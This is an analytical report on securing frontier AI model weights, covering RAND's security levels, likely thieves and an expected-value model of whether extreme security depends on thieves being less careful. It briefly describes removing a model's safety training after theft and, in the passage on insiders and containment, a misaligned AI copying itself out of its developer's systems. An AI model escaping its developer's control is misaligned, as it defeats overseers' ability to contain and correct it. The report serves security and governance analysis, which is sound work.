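# How far the case for extreme AI model weight security depends on thieves being less careful than developers

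## Model weights, security levels and likely thieves

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In the most capable language models they fill terabytes of storage, and they are the product of most of the developer's spending on computing power, data and research. Some researchers and policy writers argue that developers must protect weights from the intelligence services of the strongest states, if necessary inside government-secured projects, which are run by a state or by companies under state protection and control. They argue this partly on safety grounds, because they expect whoever steals a model to handle it less carefully than the organisation that trained it. That expectation may hold for some thieves but not others, and some arguments for security may not depend on it.

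### Why a copy is enough

Anyone who loads a trained model's weights onto suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help and get the same outputs the developer would. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so after a theft two organisations can run the same model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplied most of the vocabulary of this debate, lists two things a thief would still need after stealing the weights, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (chunks of text averaging about three quarters of a word). Training costs far more, with RAND citing $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The architecture is the structure into which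 the weights fit. It is a small amount of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

A thief also needs skilled people and software. A model of several terabytes does not fit on one chip, so engineers need code that splits it across many chips and keeps them working together. Such code is freely available for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A state or a rival AI company has staff who could adapt it, but a small criminal group might struggle to. The supply of chips determines how many copies a thief can run at once, and so whether a stolen model assists a few analysts or does the work of thousands of researchers. Banerjee, in a short blog post called *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state as short of chips as Russia could profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it could not match OpenAI's prices.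 Such a state could still use the model itself.

A thief who steals a model's weights also gets some of the developer's safety work, because the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights. The thief can remove it with further training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. The thief doesn't get the developer's usage monitoring, its filters on inputs and outputs, or the staff who investigate odd behaviour, and would have to replace any of these they wanted.

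### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) and six national-security officials. From these interviews and the published record, they compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways to reach the weights. Many are mundane, such as unpatched software, a stolen password or a forgotten second copy on a less protected server. Others come from espionage, such as bribing an engineer, getting a chosen candidate hired, reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions or tampering with equipment before delivery. The list also includes armed break-in and military takeover. The vast majority have real-world precedents. Because each can be an independent path to the weights, a company with excellent network security can still lose its model to a bribed employee.

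RAND then sorts attacking operations into five classes by resources and capabilities. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method would be for each class against an average technology company with basic protection. By these scores, eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the top two. A company that plans only for criminals can therefore overlook these eight methods. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

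| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, standard cloud protection | none specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | none specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
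| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same states but differ in how much the attacker will spend on one target. The leading cyber powers can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, whereas SL5 concerns the handful of operations they prioritize. RAND also makes more cautious claims about the higher levels. It says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations against it. Even extreme security, meaning protection at or near SL5, leaves some chance of theft.

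RAND's examples for each class of attacker may have become outdated since 2024. Riley (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns. The scale still applies, because RAND defines its classes by capacity and uses names such as "criminal syndicate" only as illustrations. But a company at SL3 can no longer assume that its defences will stop every attacker without government backing.

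### Whether SL5 is necessary or attainable

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make SL5 unnecessary. Others thought SL5 was unattainable because no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the evidence that could settle these disputes is secret. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national-security agencies.

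The need for extreme security depends on the model as well as on the attacker. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety policies, calls SL3 to SL4 "very inadequate" for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, but accepts that companies do not need stronger protection yet. It worries that a company that waits until it needs SL5 may then take a couple of years to reach it. Thiergart argues that even an imperfect effort can make attacks much more expensive.

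Another option is to deter thieves rather than block them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and hardware protection for weights in use fourth. Several members of the team work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could gain from some of the recommendations. Deterrence would not obviously benefit Irregular, so that ranking is easier to trust than the calls for more auditing.

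The fullest account of what SL5 would involve is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft, dated March 2026, was released as a paper in May. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts figures on the attacker RAND had described in words. That attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and using access that a state has built up over decades.

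The proposed defence against this attacker puts one protected zone inside another. Staff develop, train and internally use the model on a network with no outside connection. That network contains "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical cap on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if the other defences fail, because terabytes cannot leave quickly through a narrow channel. Larger transfers have to go by encrypted physical media. Five tiers of staff vetting determine who can get near the weights, and two people must approve critical operations on the model.

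The draft also protects research code that would help a rival build a comparable model, and model outputs that a rival could learn from. It is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, when using a model internally may be worth more than selling it. The Task Force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029 companies can switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Several parts remain unsolved, so the draft is still some way from showing that SL5 works. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a state. If nobody can, training one model across several distant sites may become impractical. Commercial AI chips are also a problem because their makers do not design them to withstand physical attack.

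### Where the companies stand, and the record of theft

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, from personal dealings with the companies, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. The companies' own promises are hard to place on RAND's scale. AI Lab Watch, in an undated review that may predate current policies, found that Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, and that OpenAI did not specify which attackers its standard should stop. Anthropic said it had implemented its own "ASL-3" standard, which did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company or insiders who could request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so ASL-3 is not equivalent to it.

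On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at SL3 or just below. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same report, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that neither company fully meets even SL3 and that defending against a capable state actor such as China requires much more. The SL3 placement rests on anonymous testimony about private documents, but it fits the 2025 estimate and the exceptions in Anthropic's standard. On RAND's definitions, both companies can keep out most criminals but can't count on keeping out a determined state.

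By December 2025, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that an outside attacker had stolen closed frontier weights, and no confirmed case has emerged in the year since. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The lack of a confirmed break-in is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

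### Who might steal a model

There is little public evidence about particular countries' plans, so we have to infer their likely aims from their resources and circumstances. China has the strongest combination of motive and means. RAND cites testimony from an FBI director that implies China has more than 175,000 hackers. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not mention stealing them, but a service that sees such models as a danger to its own country has reason to want a copy, both to study and to use. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be even more valuable to a thief. Banerjee imagines one that makes research five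 times faster, which a lagging country could run internally to overtake the leader if it had the chips.

Russia has fewer chips and would gain less from that strategy. It would more likely use the model for espionage, cyber operations and military planning, all of which can be done with a modest number of copies. It might also sell the model to another government, though Banerjee expects a poor price if open-weight models are only a few months behind. North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, according to figures RAND cites, and its hackers already steal money for the regime. A model good at finding software flaws would directly help them steal.

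Criminals would want much the same help with break-ins and fraud, and could also demand a ransom for not publishing the weights. Rival firms want a competitive product, but weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and a firm that sold a stolen model openly would risk discovery. A developer can train its model to give a distinctive response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspect product. Rivals can also train a model on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation, without stealing its weights. US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

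Insiders may act for money, out of grievance or loyalty to another state, or because they believe powerful models should be public. The other thieves will often get in through an insider. Thiergart describes an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Security planners also treat a misaligned AI that copies itself out of its developer's systems as a kind of insider. That threat matters for security, but it involves no second organisation whose carefulness could be compared with the developer's.

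### The safety gap

A ransomware gang and a state laboratory with its own safety researchers would not run a stolen model in the same way. To compare them with the developer, take one particular model and let *p*<sub>D</sub> be the probability that the developer causes a catastrophe by running it, through an accident or through losing control of it. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the same probability for the thief. The safety gap is the difference:

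*g* = *p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub>

If the developer's probability were 2 per cent and the thief's 5 per cent, the gap would be three percentage points. The gap is zero when the two are equally careful and negative when the thief is more careful. It can vary by thief and by model.

Hostile intent is different from carelessness, because a state that uses a stolen model to attack power stations does harm on purpose and may run the model with great care. Political values are a third factor, because a government can use a perfectly controlled model for censorship or domination.

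Both can be reasons to prevent theft even where *g* is zero. The question is how much of the case for extreme security, and for government-secured projects in particular, still holds if *g* is small or negative.

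## What the main arguments assume about the thief

People who call for extreme security usually give several reasons, and only some of those reasons depend on a thief being less careful than the developer. We can tell which ones do by dropping that premise and checking whether each conclusion still follows.

Writers who warn that a thief would strip a model's safeguards mostly mean its refusal training and the monitoring of its users, which are there to stop customers from doing harm. A state might remove both and still guard closely against accidents, so *g* could be zero. Much of the evidence in this debate is about how easily a thief can strip safeguards, so it is of little use for estimating the chance of an accident.

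### Careless thieves

The assumption appears early, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 forum post by Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher. Ladish and Heim start from the premise that mistakes in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could cause human extinction. They expect companies and states to compete to build it, and some competitors to hack the organisations that are ahead. They argue that better security would reduce the risk by "decreasing competitive pressures for AGI orgs" and by "making it harder for incautious or uncooperative actors to develop AGI systems".

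The first of these benefits would remain even if every thief were as careful as the developer. Part of the second would too, because a state can be careful and still refuse to join an agreement on safety. Ladish and Heim offer plenty of evidence that attackers can get in, including spyware that took over iPhones without the owner clicking on anything, a Chinese campaign against more than 100 American drone companies, and a break-in at the chip designer Nvidia that teenagers may have carried out. None of these cases shows how the intruders would handle AGI. Ladish and Heim also note that militaries and intelligence agencies "have access to the same arguments" that persuaded others to take AI risk seriously. This is slight evidence that thieves would be careful, because an agency that learned from those arguments that AGI was worth stealing would also have read that it was dangerous.

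Ladish gave a reason to expect thieves to be careless in a 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. By then Ladish was running Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Ladish pointed out that most plans for keeping advanced AI under control depend on whoever carries them out being cautious. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have human-level AI systems do alignment research, but the same systems could also do research that makes AI more capable. A thief would get the systems but would not be obliged to follow the plan. Ladish doubted that thieves would follow it, because they would be under pressure and because there is "quite a bit of a selection effect" among those willing to steal.

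Ladish offers no evidence for the selection effect. The effect is plausible for companies, since a firm that breaks the law to get a model may well cut other corners. It is less convincing for states. Intelligence services routinely steal foreign secrets, whatever their governments think about AI risk, and the officers who steal a model are not the engineers who would run it. The experiment Ladish does cite, in which Palisade's researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, is about refusals. Without the selection effect, Ladish's talk still has a case about misuse but loses most of its case about accidents.

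The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a different reason to expect carelessness. According to its short passage on theft, which cites no source, malicious actors with stolen weights "would not face the reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that encourage AI companies to deploy their models safely. A thief surely escapes some outside constraints, but it doesn't follow that the thief takes less care. Lawsuits and lost customers mainly discourage a company from harming other people. A state that lost control of a model in its own data centre would be among the first to suffer, so it has a reason to be careful even without the threat of lawsuits. Commercial pressure can also make a company less careful by pushing it to release a model early, and a thief with nothing to sell doesn't face that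 pressure.

The claim about constraints fits criminals best, and the passage may not have been meant to cover a government laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives reasons to prevent theft that don't depend on this claim. Stolen weights pose the same risks as open-weight models, but the stolen model is likely to be more capable. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. The report also estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds, misuse that is possible only with a stolen model today may be possible with a free download within a year.

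### A lost lead and a forced race

The best-known national-security case for protecting weights is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The chapter "Lock Down the Labs" concludes that only something close to a government project could keep weights from China. Aschenbrenner mainly fears that China will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, just before its developer uses it to speed up progress enormously. His five claims about theft and security rest on different premises.

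Aschenbrenner says that after such a theft "[a]ny lead the US had would vanish", because China could run the model to automate its own research even if it had been far behind. This claim depends on China having enough chips and electricity, which he expects because he thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States. It does not depend on China being careless, since a careful thief would also close the gap in capability, though perhaps a little more slowly. His evidence is mostly about whether theft is possible. He lists examples of state hacking and notes that Google DeepMind placed itself at the lowest level of its own security scale.

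Aschenbrenner then writes that China "may well" race ahead, "skipping all the safety precautions any responsible US AGI effort would hope to take". His reason is that even a few months' lead on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could bring a decisive military advantage. But that reason applies just as much to the United States. He is also comparing what China would do in a race with what an American project would *hope* to do without one. On his own account, the Americans would abandon much of their caution once China had the model. Both *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> would then be high, and the difference between them might be small. The chapter's only other support is a remark that China "might not have the same caution slowing it down", and he adds that some of the American caution is unreasonable.

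His third claim is that the United States "would also have to race" in response. Here theft does its damage through the developer, by raising *p*<sub>D</sub>. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years, which would leave room for, say, an extra six months of alignment research, with a lead of one to two months, which would leave "no room at all to get safety right". This could happen even if the thief were very careful, as long as American leaders feared losing. But the argument does assume that the developer has the longer lead and would use it for safety.

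Some critics think better security could make the race worse. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model, so protecting weights makes winning more valuable. Jordan makes the same argument in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, but objects that it implies nobody would pay to develop AGI while security is weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to do that. Jordan also accepts that the case for security is "much stronger" for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

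Aschenbrenner's fourth claim is about misuse. He argues that any new weapons of mass destruction a superintelligence could invent "would rapidly proliferate to dozens of rogue states". He calls such states "reckless", but his argument doesn't depend on their being careless. He compares the situation to that of nuclear weapons, which the United States tries to keep from rogue states even though its own arsenal would remain far ahead of theirs. The danger that such states would use nuclear weapons deliberately is enough to justify that policy.

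The fifth claim doesn't involve a thief. Aschenbrenner calls security "the first line of defense against uncontrolled or misaligned AI systems", because isolating a data centre to keep out spies may also stop a dangerous model from escaping. He gives no evidence that the same measures would work for both purposes.

Dropping the assumption that the thief is careless therefore removes one of the five claims. But that claim is important, because it lets Aschenbrenner treat American victory and human safety as nearly the same cause. If China would be about as careful as the United States, someone who wants to avoid catastrophe but has no preference about which country leads is left with the claims about the forced race, rogue states and containment. The lost lead would matter to that person only through its effect on the race.

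### Deliberate misuse

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, was "most concerned about just the abuse of these models to do something terrible". Some groups want to cause mass death, and Nevo thinks AI could help them most in biology.

Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon lose its value as better ones appeared. Nevo answered that this depends on what the defender fears. A thief's competitive advantage fades as the developer trains better models, although it could amount to years for some thieves. The danger of abuse doesn't fade in the same way, because a model that can help someone make a bioweapon can still do so after the developer has trained a better one. This is a good answer about the developer's own progress, but it doesn't consider that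 guarding the older weights achieves much less once an open-weight model can give the same help.

As evidence that people would try to use AI to cause catastrophic harm, Nevo cited ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that someone built on GPT-4 within a month of its launch and instructed to destroy humanity. The agent did not get far, and its maker used ordinary access to GPT-4 rather than stolen weights, so the episode is evidence of intent but not of what theft would add. Nevo's case does not depend on a thief having accidents, so it would be unaffected if thieves were as careful as developers.

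RAND's report makes more limited claims than its lead author does. It leaves open which models need SL5, saying that the choice depends on a model's capabilities, whether they threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. In a joint talk, *The AI Security Landscape*, Nevo and his co-author on the report, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, argue for security both to protect the nation and to stop attackers from bypassing safety measures. Gekker and colleagues add that a thief could redistribute "an unconstrained version of the model at scale", making it available to people who could never have stolen it.

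*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, develops the misuse argument at length. It begins with the barriers that have limited terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had little expertise when it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. With expert help from an AI, a similar group might make a pathogen that spreads by itself. Defenders would struggle to keep up because cures take a long time to develop, and power and water systems often run unpatched software for years.

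*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes between states and terrorists. Superpowers can deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to deny them the means to do harm, including advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models. This non-proliferation argument resembles the one for guarding enriched uranium, and it mainly assumes that the thief wants to do harm.

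Carelessness plays a small part in Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. They want chips to stay with "more responsible states rather than rogue actors", and they warn that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing an AI agent without safeguards. But they do not assume that China would be less careful than the United States. They argue that officials in any competing power might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind, so their argument about the superpowers works even if both are equally careful.

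They also reject extreme security, partly because they fear that fortifying a project would alarm rival states. One passage is headed "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible", and they recommend protection against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3. They list weight theft among the covert moves a state might make against a rival's project.

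Terrorists cannot mount the operations that SL5 exists to stop, so the risk of terrorist misuse does not by itself justify SL5. Anyone who argues from misuse to SL5, including Nevo, must also assume that a major state would use the model for mass harm itself, or would sell or leak the weights to someone who would. None of these possibilities requires the state to be bad at controlling AI, but a leak does require it to be bad at guarding its copy, so the thief's own security is still relevant to the misuse argument.

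### National power

Some recent calls for security do not discuss how safely a thief would handle a stolen model. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) fears that China will reach advanced AGI first, through its own work or through espionage and sabotage, and gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". Arnold wants staff with security clearances, government-audited data centres and state secrecy for the riskiest models, though not necessarily a full Manhattan Project. He also supports a bipartisan US bill that would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for advanced AI.

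Arnold's evidence that China would try to steal a model is strong. The FBI has said it opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, and US prosecutors have charged a Chinese national with plotting to steal AI technology from Google. The evidence that developers are vulnerable includes a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. The claim that having the model would lead to a monopoly on power has much less support. A monopoly would also require China to overtake the United States, whereas theft alone would leave both countries with the same model.

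The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, makes a narrower argument about models that developers use internally but have not released. China could use stolen copies to strengthen its military and economy, or distil them into smaller models that need fewer chips, which would weaken American export controls. The piece gives some direct evidence for the military use, since the Chinese military already uses American open-source models. It also cites estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind. A gap that short limits how much time a theft could save China, and is hard to reconcile with Gekker and colleagues' claim that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Both can be right if they apply to different thieves, because North Korea is much further behind than China.

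The argument about power in Arnold and The Cipher Brief would hold even if China's safety practice turned out to be better than America's. If anything, a careful thief strengthens it, since a government that keeps its stolen model under control can get more military use out of it. But the argument does depend on which country the reader sides with. Someone in Brazil or India could accept every fact in both pieces and still not see why their own country should want the American lead protected.

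### The missing numbers

The figures these writers give are mostly about the chance of theft or the burden of preventing it, and none of them offers a cost-benefit analysis of extreme security. Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure that any given one would not steal them. If each decides independently, the chance that at least one steals the weights is nearly two-thirds. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert's view that only a government project could bring China's chance of success down to "single digits", and uses a 10 per cent slowdown in research to illustrate the burden. Ladish guesses that SL5 might take a third of a company's budget.

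*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a 2025 essay by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, comes closest to weighing costs against benefits, though without numbers. Brundage accepts that protecting every secret would slow research too much. He proposes concentrating on weights, which are large files that few employees need to handle directly, and aiming to make them more expensive to steal than to recreate. That target makes no reference to how careful the thief would be. Even if it is met, a state that can afford to train its own model may do so and end up with a similar one.

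RAND's later report on protecting algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, is "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive", and RAND tells organisations to do their own cost-benefit analyses. Several of these writers assume that a thief would be less careful than the developer, but none of them estimates *p*<sub>T</sub>, *p*<sub>D</sub> or the difference between them.

The table shows how much each argument relies on five premises. "Weaker safety practice" is the premise that needs a positive safety gap. "Lost lead" means that theft narrows the developer's lead, and "national power" means that the thief's country gains military or economic strength. A "main" premise is one the argument relies on heavily, and a "secondary" premise only adds support.

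| Argument | Weaker safety practice | Lost lead | Misuse | National power | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish and Heim | Main | Main, through competitive pressure | Secondary | – | – |
| Ladish's 2024 talk | Main | – | Main | – | – |
| Situational Awareness | Secondary | Main | Secondary | Main | Secondary |
| Nevo, in Rodriguez and Harris | – | Secondary | Main | Secondary | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Secondary, for rogue actors only | – | Main | – | – |
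| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Secondary | – | Main | – | – |
| Gekker and colleagues | – | Main | Main | Main | – |
| Arnold | – | Main | Secondary | Main | – |
| The Cipher Brief | – | Main | Secondary | Main | – |

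## How the value of security changes with the safety gap

A simple expected-value model can illustrate how wide the safety gap would have to be for extreme security to be worth its cost. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. Let *d* stand for *p*<sub>D</sub>, the developer's probability of catastrophe, and *t* for *p*<sub>T</sub>, the thief's. The safety gap is then *g* = *t* − *d*.

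### The terms of the model

The net benefit of extra security is

*B* = Δ*p* · *s* · (*A* + *E* + *M*) − *C*

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*p* | Fall in the probability of theft that the extra security brings about | 0.40 |
| *s* | Share of the harm that a substitute would not have caused anyway | 0.50 |
| *A* | Accident risk that the thief adds | depends on *d* and *t* |
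| *E* | Developer's extra accident risk from having a shorter lead | 0.03 |
| *M* | Added risk of deliberate misuse | 0.02 |
| *C* | Cost of the extra security | 0.02 |

*B*, *A*, *E*, *M* and *C* are all in units of catastrophe probability. If *B* is 0.01, the security is worth as much as cutting the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. An event counts as catastrophic here if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, which is the definition used in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

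Security only helps when it stops a theft that would otherwise have succeeded, which happens 40 times in 100 in the example. Even then it prevents only part of the harm, because a thief who fails may get a comparable model through its own research, distillation or an open-weight release. With *s* at one half, each theft prevented avoids half the harm. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.2, so the three harms in brackets must add up to at least five times *C* for the security to be worthwhile.

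Δ*p* is the difference between two levels of security, not between SL5 and no security. If a company is already near SL3, SL5 mostly adds protection against states, so *t* should be the value for a state. Combining a *t* based on a ransomware gang's carelessness with a Δ*p* based on an intelligence service will overstate the benefit.

The value of *s* depends on how soon a substitute arrives and how much the weights are worth by themselves. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if models come to rely on more computing power for each answer, a thief still has to pay for that power and saves only the cost of training.

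*C* is the hardest term to put into these units, because security takes money and time. One way is to estimate what increase in the chance of catastrophe would be just as bad as spending that money and time. Part of *C* may already be a change in risk, since isolation rules that slow down safety researchers could raise *d*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to compare racing with cooperation, and they warn readers to pay attention only to the order of the numbers. The order is enough for their argument, but not for a cost-benefit sum, because whether *B* is positive depends on the sizes of the terms.

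### Three ways to count the added accident risk

The safety gap compares the developer with the thief, but after a theft both have the model. *A* depends on how often the thief would cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway, which in turn depends on how the thief's failures are related to the developer's.

Suppose their failures are independent, so that knowing whether one would fail tells us nothing about the other. Both avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is *d* + *t* − *dt*. Subtracting the developer's own risk leaves

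*A* = (1 − *d*)*t*

If the developer and the thief each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the theft raises the total chance from 10 to 19 per cent. *A* is then 0.09 even though the safety gap is zero. A more careful thief adds less risk, but any thief with some chance of causing a catastrophe adds some.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a similar calculation in an economic model of competing AI companies, where a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. In Gan's main example, three companies racing at full speed have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe between them. If each brings its own fixed hazard, one company alone at the same speed would have a 37 per cent chance. Gan mostly assumes instead that the companies divide a fixed total hazard, so adding another equally fast company does not change the total risk. Gan chose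 that assumption to isolate the companies' incentives, not to estimate how another company would affect the risk.

A thief's failures may instead overlap with the developer's, because both run the same weights. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the model, ranked by how hard they are to control, with nobody knowing which one the developer has trained. A developer with *d* = 0.10 loses control of the ten worst. A thief with *t* = 0.30 loses control of the 30 worst, but ten of those would have caused a catastrophe at the developer anyway, so the theft adds 20. A thief with *t* = 0.05 fails only with the five worst, all of which the developer would have lost control of too, and adds nothing. The formula for completely shared failures is

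*A* = max(*t* − *d*, 0)

A third possibility is that the danger lies in one step that only one organisation will take, such as building the first superintelligence. Suppose the developer would certainly take that step if there were no theft, and that a theft gives the thief a probability π of getting there first. The risk changes from *d* to (1 − π)*d* + π*t*, so

*A* = π(*t* − *d*)

This is negative when the thief is safer, because the theft may hand the dangerous step to the more careful organisation.

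Models of AI races often assume that only the winner's safety counts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a well-known 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competitors each choose how much safety to trade for speed and the winner's choice sets the chance of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to two states that can either pause, with no risk, or race, with a 15 per cent risk. Under some conditions the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. If a theft gave the trailing state an even chance of winning, *A* would be half of 0.15, or 0.075.

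An even chance is a guess. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a comparable probability for states that have agreed not to race. The first state to break the agreement has a close to 0.5 chance of winning if the other side notices quickly, and a much higher chance if it can build a lead in secret. Secrecy would help a thief in the same way, but a thief with far fewer chips than the developer could have a π well below 0.5.

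### A worked example

The table gives *B* for three thieves, with *d* = 0.10, π = 0.5 and the other values as above.

| Thief's risk *t* | Safety gap *g* | *B* if failures are independent | *B* if failures are shared | *B* if only the winner counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.008 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.001 | −0.010 | −0.015 |

For the first figure, *A* is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. Adding *E* and *M* gives 0.32. A fifth of that is 0.064, and subtracting the cost of 0.02 leaves 0.044.

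If the thief is three times as likely as the developer to cause a catastrophe, the security is worth buying on all three counts. If the two are equally likely to cause one, it is worth buying only if their failures are independent. If the thief is half as likely, *B* is negative on all three counts, but only slightly when failures are independent.

We can find the break-even point by setting *B* to zero and solving for *A*:

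*A* = *C* / (Δ*p* · *s*) − *E* − *M* = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05

If failures are independent, 0.9*t* must equal 0.05, so *t* is about 0.056. The security would therefore be worthwhile even against a thief slightly more than half as risky as the developer. If failures are shared, *t* has to reach 0.15, a safety gap of five percentage points. If only the winner counts, *t* has to reach 0.20, a gap of ten points.

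These thresholds change a lot when the other terms do. If the lost lead does more damage, so that *E* is 0.10 instead of 0.03, then with shared failures and no safety gap, *B* becomes 0.2 × (0 + 0.10 + 0.02) − 0.02, or 0.004. It stays at 0.004 even if the thief is safer than the developer, because a safer thief cannot make *A* negative. On these numbers, the forced race that Aschenbrenner fears, together with misuse, would justify the security.

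Gan also runs the model assuming a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. There, slowing every company enough to add one month lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly 1.3 percentage points, so an *E* of 0.03 would be like losing a little over two months.

The availability of substitutes matters about as much. If no substitute existed, *s* would be 1, and *E* and *M* alone would exactly cover the cost. If *s* were 0.25, because an open-weight model was close behind, the break-even value of *t* would rise to about 0.17 with independent failures, 0.25 with shared failures and 0.40 if only the winner counts. With *s* that low, a critic could agree that the safety gap is large and still reject SL5.

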